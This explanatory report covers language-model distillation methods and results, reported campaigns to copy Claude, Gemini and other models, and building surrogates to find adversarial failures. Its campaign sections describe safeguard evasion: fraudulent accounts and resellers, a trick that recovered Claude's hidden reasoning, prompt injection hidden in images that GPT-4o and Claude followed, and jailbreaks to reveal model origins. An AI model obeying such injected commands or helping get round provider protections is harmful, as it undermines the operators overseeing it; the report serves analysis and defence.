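In distillation, the student is usually an existing language model whose weights anyone can download. Training adjusts those weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. The copier can calculate the loss from the teacher's probabilities or its text.

### Matching probabilities or matching text

If the teacher's probabilities are available, the loss can compare them with the student's for every token in the vocabulary. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the paper that popularised the method, first divides each logit by a number called the temperature, τ:

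pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where zᵢ is the teacher's logit for token i and pᵢ is the resulting probability. The student's probabilities, qᵢ, come from its own logits by the same formula. The loss is then

L = τ² Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments to the student's weights by a factor of about τ². Multiplying the divergence by τ² cancels this shrinkage, which matters when the copier also trains the student on known correct answers.

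A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens count for more in the loss. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one option. For example, a teacher with logits of 8, 4 and 0 gives three tokens probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, so the last two hardly affect the loss. At a temperature of 4, the same logits give 67%, 24% and 9%.

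If only the teacher's text is available, the copier trains the student to make that text likely:

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and q is the student's probability for that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. This training is ordinary fine-tuning, except that a model generated the answers.

The text contains much less information than the probabilities. Suppose a teacher has a vocabulary of three words and completes "She poured the milk into the" with "glass" 67% of the time, "cup" 24% and "sink" 9%. On one occasion it writes "glass". The table compares three possible students at a temperature of 1.

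| | glass | cup | sink | Loss from the probabilities | Loss from the word "glass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student A** | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0 | 0.41 |
| **Student B** | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| **Student C** | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Student A is a perfect copy. When the students are scored on the single word alone, A gets the same score as student B, which writes far too often that milk is poured into the sink. Student C gets the best score, even though it is the worst copy of the three.

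Over many samples, the teacher sometimes writes "cup" or "sink", and the text losses average 0.83, 0.99 and 1.56, which puts the students in the right order. But estimating the 9% probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 1,000 samples, whereas an API that returns the probabilities gives it in a single query. In practice, copiers rarely repeat a prompt that often and instead rely on similar sentences elsewhere in the data.

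*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared training a student model on a teacher model's text with two methods that use the teacher's probabilities. Learning from probabilities clearly improved students' ability to follow instructions, but learning from text alone was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics and common-sense questions, text alone also helped, and the methods differed little on average. Most outside copiers have to use text because few APIs return full probabilities, and these are hard to compare if the two models divide text into different tokens.

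### From prompts to a trained student

The copier first chooses prompts. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to find how little data a student model needs to learn to reason. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics problems from websites, and added some of their own, including 182 from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics.

Next, the copier sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the replies. Muennighoff and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned its reasoning as well as its answers. A commercial copier may have to spread its queries over many accounts, as in the campaigns that Anthropic has reported. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives a cost of $173 for 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. At that price, 59,000 queries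 would cost about $1,000.

Filtering removes replies that would teach the student little or nothing. Muennighoff and colleagues discarded failed queries and badly formatted text, which left 51,581 examples. They then removed every question that either of two models could answer, which left 24,496. Finally, they picked 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 subjects, favouring those with longer reasoning.

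Many copiers also discard wrong answers, which is easy for mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that a computer can test. Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong answers, and only 53.6% of the answers in their final set were correct. Checking answers does not remove everything unwanted, because a teacher's dispositions can pass to a student through correct answers, an effect studied in *Imprinting* (2026).

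The copier then fine-tunes the student on the remaining examples. For s1 this took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

A student fine-tuned on the teacher's text never practises continuing its own. In use, it may make an early mistake and then have to continue from text unlike anything in its training. Some copiers therefore add a stage in which the student writes its own answer to each prompt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the teacher's answer more likely relative to the student's. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which three of the six copying methods go beyond fine-tuning in ways like this. If the copier has access to the teacher's probabilities, the teacher can instead score every token the student writes.

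### Why written reasoning is worth more than answers

A student model trained only on the fact that 17 × 24 is 408 learns just that fact. If the teacher model also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408, the student can learn a method that works for other numbers. Each step is also easier to predict from the one before it than the final answer is from the question.

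Reasoning also provides far more training data per question than a final answer does. Answers in the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school math students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each carries at most 10 bits of information. Zhang and colleagues used data in which R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote about 6,100 tokens of reasoning per problem, and the student trains on every token. A student that has learned to write out its steps can also do more calculation before it answers, because it runs the whole network again for each token and can refer back to earlier results.

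Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of including R1's reasoning in a student model's training data. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, on R1's final answers to 10,000 problems, and another on both the answers and the full reasoning. The MATH500 benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

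| Training | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| **R1's answers only** | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| **R1's reasoning and answers** | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Training on the answers alone made the student worse. Training it on the reasoning as well raised its JEEBench score by half but barely improved its MATH500 score, probably because its developers had already optimised it for such problems. A student based on Meta's Llama 3.1 improved at mathematics but got worse at programming, whether or not its training data included the reasoning.

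Commercial providers usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. This reduces, but does not eliminate, what a copier can learn. Zhang and colleagues found that a separate model can write plausible reasoning to fit the answers and summaries, and that student models improve when trained on this reasoning.

### R1 and s1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with the main alternative, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the training program makes its successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek relied on this method to train R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The company then used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller open models on them without reinforcement learning.

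For comparison, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to one of the same small models, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning** | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
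| **Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1** | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| **R1 itself** | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled student outscored the model trained with reinforcement learning on every test, and on AIME it came within about seven points of a teacher roughly 20 times its size. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation.

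The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, R1, by reinforcement learning. The result therefore favours distillation only where a stronger model already exists. DeepSeek expected that progress beyond existing models would still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also noted that reinforcement learning after distillation could improve the students substantially, so the two methods can be combined.

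The s1 study showed that far fewer examples could produce much of the gain. Its student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before training and 15 after training on 1,000 examples. The teacher solved 18. Muennighoff and colleagues then made the student reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its score to 17.

The researchers selected the thousand examples carefully. Training on a random thousand from the same collection gave 11 correct answers, while training on all 59,000 gave 16 but took more than 50 times as much computing. The researchers had queried Gemini about all 59,000 questions before choosing, so the method reduces the computing needed for training but not the number of queries.

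Results from other models of the same size show that both the choice of teacher and the number of examples matter. The figures come from the early 2025 s1 study.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct** | None | None | 26.7% |
| **Sky-T1** | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| **s1, without added "Wait"** | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% |
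| **Bespoke-32B** | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-32B** | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student had already learned to reason during pre-training on trillions of tokens, and that the thousand examples merely activated this ability. That would explain why the training worked even when almost half the answers in the set were wrong. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the same conclusion more firmly, but it presents the same experiment, so it adds no independent support.

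Developers have since moved towards better teachers and more data. The s1 team improved its model by replacing Gemini's reasoning with R1's, and called the new version s1.1. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenThoughts, a public collection of problems with R1's reasoning and answers, has 114,000 examples, and the later OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million. A thousand examples can be enough to make a strong base model reason at length, but nobody has shown that a model trained on so few can match one trained on hundreds of thousands.

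### The objection that copies learn only style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023) that copying a model's answers transfers much less than it appears to. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

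On tests with known answers, however, the copies did not improve at factual questions, programming or problem-solving, even with more training data. They had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the model used a list 13% of the time before it was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and 81% afterward, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second attempt. In one example, the copy explained a technical concept in the same confident format as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong.

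The researchers also trained copies for a single task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a standard test, and trained the copies only on those.

| Percentage correct on Natural Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 17 | 20 |
| **After training on general conversations** | 10 | 15 |
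| **After training on similar questions** | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger copy closed almost two-thirds of the gap on this task. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one skill is feasible, but copying everything would take an enormous and varied dataset or a better base model. They thought open developers would gain more from building better base models. They also acknowledged they had tried only simple ways of collecting data.

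R1 and s1 overturn the broadest version of this conclusion, because their students became much better at solving problems. Unlike copiers in 2023, those in 2025 had long written reasoning to train on and much stronger base models. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the reasoning by using the same student and the same problems throughout.

The newer results do not refute the finding about factual knowledge. AIME problems test method more than memory, and a student model cannot work out by reasoning a fact it has never encountered. The 2025 students also trained on many mathematics problems and were then tested on mathematics, so Gudibande and colleagues' results for single skills would partly predict their success. The same paper's advice about base models also still looks sound, since s1 would not have worked if Qwen had learned little mathematics beforehand.

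Some evidence still suggests that students copy style. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang, which found that small students' gains came largely from imitating style rather than learning complex reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that the words whose ranking changed most after such training were ones like "wait", "but" and "let". But these words can also help a model reason. A model that writes "wait" often goes on to check its last step, and s1 solved two more AIME problems when researchers inserted the word. Style and ability are therefore harder to separate in reasoning than in the chatbot answers of 2023.

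### Solving the same tasks and giving the same answers

A student's capability is how many tasks it solves, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answers as the teacher. Suppose the teacher and the student each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They agree on all 100 if they make identical mistakes, but on only 60 if they never miss the same question. The student's test score is 80 in both cases, because it measures only capability.

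Students often have low fidelity to their teachers even when nothing seems to prevent a close match. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that image classifiers could make very different predictions from their teachers despite being large enough to reproduce them perfectly. A student with the same design as its teacher sometimes did better than the teacher on new images because it had failed to match it. For language models, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant link between students' accuracy in mathematics and how often they agreed with their teachers. Accurate students did not necessarily reproduce the teacher's reasoning either, although the study measured this by overlap in wording, which would miss the same argument in different words.

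The training method affects whether a copy is capable or faithful to the original. Training it to match the original model's probabilities rewards it for reproducing the original's mistakes too. Discarding wrong answers improves the data for someone who wants a capable product, but it removes the examples an attacker would need to build a surrogate with the same weaknesses.

### What a student can absorb

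Training on long reasoning can harm a student model that is too small. Li and colleagues trained students of different sizes on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length, and the other from a model of the same size that writes short explanations. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

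| Student's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 billion** | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| **1.5 billion** | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| **3 billion** | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| **7 billion** | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| **14 billion** | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| **32 billion** | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

The smallest students learned more from a teacher with 3 billion parameters than from one with 72 billion. Training the 3-billion-parameter student on one part long reasoning to four parts short reasoning raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

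A student model's prior training matters as well as its size. Li and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics learned from long reasoning much better than a general model of the same size. This helps to explain why DeepSeek's smallest student, which also had 1.5 billion parameters and started as a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, did well after training on R1's long reasoning. It scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. DeepSeek also used about 100 times as many training examples as Li and colleagues.

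DeepSeek's larger students show the same effect. The 70-billion-parameter student based on Llama scored 70.0% on AIME, while the 14-billion-parameter student based on Qwen scored 69.7%. Both learned from R1, so what the Qwen model had learned beforehand apparently made up for its being a fifth of the size.

Ramesh and colleagues found that the smallest students gained the most, which seems to contradict these results. Distillation raised average mathematics scores by 10.4 points more than ordinary fine-tuning did for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.2 points more for a 7-billion-parameter model. But their problems were mostly school arithmetic, their text was limited to 256 tokens, and their teachers had no more than 14 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter student had little left to gain from such teachers, whereas even a 70-billion-parameter student could still gain from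 R1.

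## The copying campaigns reported since 2024

American AI companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. The best evidence is in the companies' logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, but the accusers have published enough dates, counts and model names for others to check some of their claims.

### What the companies have reported

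On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on China. According to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training its models on ChatGPT's outputs and of continuing to do so over the previous year.

On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The sender told Gemini to write its reasoning in the language of the question. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It didn't name a company or country behind the campaign, but it blamed such attempts in general on private firms and researchers around the world. Mahmood, a policy analyst, testified to Congress that Elon Musk's xAI has accused Chinese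 companies too.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's reply. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, it accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added new companies and much larger counts.

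| Accused | Published | Period covered | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | February | Not given | 150,000 | – |
| **Moonshot** | February | Not given | 3.4 million | – |
| **MiniMax** | February | Not given | 13 million | – |
| **Alibaba** | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| **Alibaba** | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
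| **Moonshot** | September | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| **DeepSeek** | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| **Xiaomi** | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover periods too uneven to be used for ranking the companies. The two Alibaba counts also overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Either Alibaba's campaign grew after the June letter or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, an average of about one request per account every 100 seconds.

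Anthropic attributed the first three campaigns by matching IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Data linking an account to a named employee is much better evidence than a suspicious pattern of prompts, but readers have only Anthropic's description of that data. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the accused companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

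The copiers may since have turned to Google's models. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cites unnamed people who say Chinese developers are rushing to distil Google's latest models because Anthropic and OpenAI have made theirs harder to distil. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that Google DeepMind is banning suspicious accounts.

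### Resold access and hidden reasoning

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there reach it through resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or uses stolen API keys, and passes its customers' requests through them. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The software for relaying requests is easy to get. ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems* reports a committee's finding that people had copied and modified two public versions of it about 11,000 times.

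Some resellers also save and sell the conversations that pass through them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts so it could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations. That is a reasonable inference, though a reseller could also make money just by selling access.

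The campaigns mostly targeted written reasoning, which teaches a student model far more than answers alone. Alibaba's requests each included a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning between special tags before answering. Another laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, tried a different way of extracting the reasoning in each of more than 12,000 requests. Most failed, and the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

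Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way around one of Anthropic's protections. Claude's API returned a code instead of the full reasoning, and the system could use that code to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. The two companies saved the code, opened a new session with it, and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. DeepSeek picked out customers using coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Both companies then used saved conversations to extract reasoning for training.

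A developer that queries a competitor's model always reveals something about its own work, and by relaying requests these companies also exposed their customers' work to an American company. One person, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with China's armed forces, asked what seemed to be Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of an individual in Chengdu. Another relayed request contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

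### The American government's accusations

The White House accused China of large-scale copying in an April 2026 memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he wrote that distillation let foreign developers release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

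The most detailed official account of the campaigns is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai collected billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They also allege that the campaigns began by late 2024 and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory includes recommended defences for American companies.

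The skills the agencies list go beyond reasoning and programming. DeepSeek allegedly sought help with legal work, creative and professional writing, and following the rules of other companies' APIs. Alibaba wanted customer-service dialogue and image creation as well as software engineering. StepFun concentrated on programming and on agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to the agencies, MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

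The agencies judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. This is a weaker claim than saying it ordered or paid for them.

### Checking the advisory's dates

The NSA, CISA and the FBI state that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Several of those models came out after that period, including OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025.

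DeepSeek also released later versions under both names. The table shows which models on the agencies' list had become available by each release. It leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not exact names of OpenAI products.

| DeepSeek version | Release date | Models on the list that had come out since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| **V3** | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both already available |
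| **R1** | 20 January 2025 | None |
| **V3-0324** | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| **R1-0528** | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 previews; Claude Sonnet 4, six days earlier |
| **V3.1** | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4; Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, about two weeks earlier |
| **V3.2-Exp** | 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same day |
| **V3.2** | 1 December 2025 | None |

GPT-5 came out too late to have contributed to either version of R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to the December 2025 release of V3.2. The agencies may have meant "R1 and V3" as names for whole families of models, but then the period they gave should have run to the end of the year. Of the models listed, the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous, could have learned only from GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model. None of these was a reasoning model, so the list contains no obvious source for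 R1's long reasoning.

The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. A later version of M2 could have used it. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the sources for Moonshot, but OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to download and use, so training on its outputs is hardly theft.

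NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The claim is possible but needs qualifying. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and three days later shut off access for everyone, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes to new US export controls. Even if access returned quickly, Fable 5's answers could have entered only a late stage of K3's training, because pre-training a model of that size takes months, while fine-tuning on new answers can be much faster. According to Anthropic's September account, the campaigns since February targeted its Opus models, and only one distillation case involved Fable. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed also went to Opus.

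These errors make the advisory a poor guide to which Chinese model learned from which American one. They weaken the general charge of copying less, because Anthropic has separately described campaigns by five of the six companies, all except StepFun. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may repeat some of the same evidence.

### What a count of exchanges can show

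A large request count shows that someone wanted a model's answers enough to maintain thousands of accounts, but not how many of those answers went into training. Anthropic's totals include several other uses. Zhipu sent more than 3 million requests in ten days, mostly to clean up text it had already collected. Other companies had Claude grade their own models' answers or write training tasks. Alibaba also used Claude to develop the systems it trains its models on, and the agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary programming.

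Some of these uses can improve a model without copying Claude's text. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked it for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

The count can also be too low. It leaves out transcripts bought from resellers and accounts that Anthropic never detected. One exchange may be a single sentence or a long programming session, so two campaigns with equal counts could have collected very different amounts of text.

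More exchanges do not necessarily mean a better copy, since the s1 team's student model improved greatly with only 1,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek could therefore have been useful, while much of Alibaba's 151 million may have been redundant. Anthropic reports that its own research produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This shows what a copier could achieve, but measuring what one did achieve would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the accused companies have the data for that.

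Outsiders can look for traces of copying in the finished models. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who used jailbreaks to make Chinese models reveal where they came from. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. But the web contains a lot of text written by chatbots, including statements of who made them, and a model can learn these in pre-training even if its developer never queried Claude or ChatGPT. The study is therefore evidence of exposure to American models' outputs, but much weaker evidence of a deliberate campaign.

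Watermarks would be better evidence. A provider can make its model favour certain words in a statistical pattern that readers do not notice, and a student model trained on enough of that text may reproduce the pattern. Cheung cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the government has found American watermarks in many Chinese models. Published test results would let other researchers judge how strong the patterns are and how often they occur by chance.

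### What a campaign would cost

The cost of the answers at list prices is roughly

C = N × t × p,

where N is the number of exchanges, t is the average number of tokens in a reply and p is the price per token. Daily AI Bites (2026) gives Claude's price as $25 per million output tokens. The average length is the main uncertainty. The advisory's "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests something like 1,000 tokens per exchange. Requests for full reasoning would produce longer replies, perhaps the 6,000 or so that R1 writes for a mathematics problem.

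| Campaign | Exchanges | Cost at 1,000 tokens each | Cost at 6,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek, reported in February** | 150,000 | $3,750 | $22,500 |
| **Alibaba, reported in June** | 28.8 million | $720,000 | $4.3 million |
| **Alibaba, reported in September** | 151 million | $3.8 million | $22.7 million |

The estimate leaves out the price of the input. Input costs little for a short question, but a programming agent may resend its whole history at every step, which could cost more than the replies. The copiers probably paid less than list price, though. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the copiers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and resellers who use stolen cards and keys can undercut the official price. A company of Alibaba's size could afford even the highest figure in the table.

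The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training costs misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* calls this the advisory's sharpest point. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covers only the final training run of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. At list prices, the 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have added less than 1% to the figure. The alleged collection from other companies' models could have cost more, but the agencies give no total for DeepSeek.

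### Replies to the accusations

The accused companies have offered little detail in response. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published its account. Moonshot later denied the accusation over Kimi K3. K3's training data could show whether the accusation is true, but only Moonshot has it. The Chinese government has rejected the American charges.

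A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai questions the motives behind the White House memo, arguing that the United States wants to keep access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. That may well be true and is a good reason to examine the American evidence closely, but it does not affect whether the campaigns took place.

Others defend distillation itself as common practice. Cheung cites Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, who argues that the bans on distillation in American companies' terms of service are practically unenforceable. Copyright protects the way something is expressed, but distillation copies a model's abilities. Han proposes that China let its developers distil foreign models whether or not the owners agree, as long as they pay the owners a set fee, which implies that the owners are due something.

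Critics also accuse American companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books the company had obtained from pirate libraries. A company that used millions of books without consent has a weak case for arguing that others may never learn from text it produced. But using false identities and stolen payment cards would be fraud even if everyone were free to train on a model's answers. Responsibility for the fraud is less clear when a reseller opened the accounts and the developer only bought access from it.

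Americans also distil Chinese models, as the s1 team did with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's licence allows this, so the case shows that distillation is ordinary practice, but not that Americans do it against the owner's wishes.

### Distillation in Chinese military research

In July 2026, Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung describes Jamestown's findings paper by paper. The findings cover work ranging from copying American models to making Chinese ones small enough for cheap hardware. Only the copying is evidence of the practice that American companies complain about.

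| Researchers | What they did | Source of the training outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **A PLA unit, 2025** | Trained small models to summarise computer code | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| **Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, 2024** | Generated eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones and trained on them | OpenAI's InstructGPT |
| **North University of China, 2025** | Built a text classifier and proposed it for monitoring social media | Claude |
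| **A smart-city institute of China Electronics Technology Group, 2025** | Shrank a security model to recognise faces on processors in street cameras | Apparently a Chinese model |
| **Air Force Engineering University and two other PLA bodies, 2025** | Built a surrogate from several models and developed attacks on it | Not identified |

The PLA unit's work on GPT-3.5 is the clearest military case. Its researchers reported that the student's summaries of code did not differ significantly from the teacher's in accuracy, completeness or concision. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, while Reuters describes its work as intelligence and cyber operations. The result is believable because summarising code is a narrow task, and earlier research had shown that small models can copy single skills well. It does not show that the unit acquired GPT-3.5's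 other abilities or put the copy into service.

The Xidian case involves a paramilitary police force, and the North University of China is a civilian institution with roots in the arms industry. Cheung notes that OpenAI's current terms forbid training competing models on its outputs and forbid national-security uses without its approval.

Other papers in the review have less to do with copying American models. The title of one, from the University of Science and Technology of China, describes a backdoor attack in federated learning, a method in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Cheung presents the paper as an attempt to hide distillation from a model's defences, but the researchers used distillation to make a sabotaged contribution look normal, not to disguise a copy of Claude or ChatGPT. A group at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written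 commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. The group was probing the models' behaviour, which did not require copying them.

Military use of a Chinese model is also separate from how its developer trained it. The US think tank CNAS (2026) reports that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. If DeepSeek distilled American models, the unit may benefit without having to copy anything itself.

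Publication takes a year or two, so these papers mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung therefore treats them as showing the minimum that Chinese military researchers can do now. The papers are probably also an incomplete sample, because researchers who have distilled a foreign model for secret work have good reason not to publish.

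## Probing a model to predict and defeat it

An opponent who can predict when a system will fail can exploit the failure without building a similar system. For example, PALLADIUM's false aircraft showed how small an aircraft had to look before Soviet operators missed it. Someone facing an AI model might similarly want to know which camouflage hides a vehicle from it, or which kinds of picture it misidentifies.

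### Searching for failures on a surrogate

An opponent who has trained a surrogate can do most of the search for failures offline. With the surrogate's weights, a program can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output. The program then combines many such changes to produce an adversarial example, an input that looks ordinary to a person but makes the surrogate give a wrong answer.

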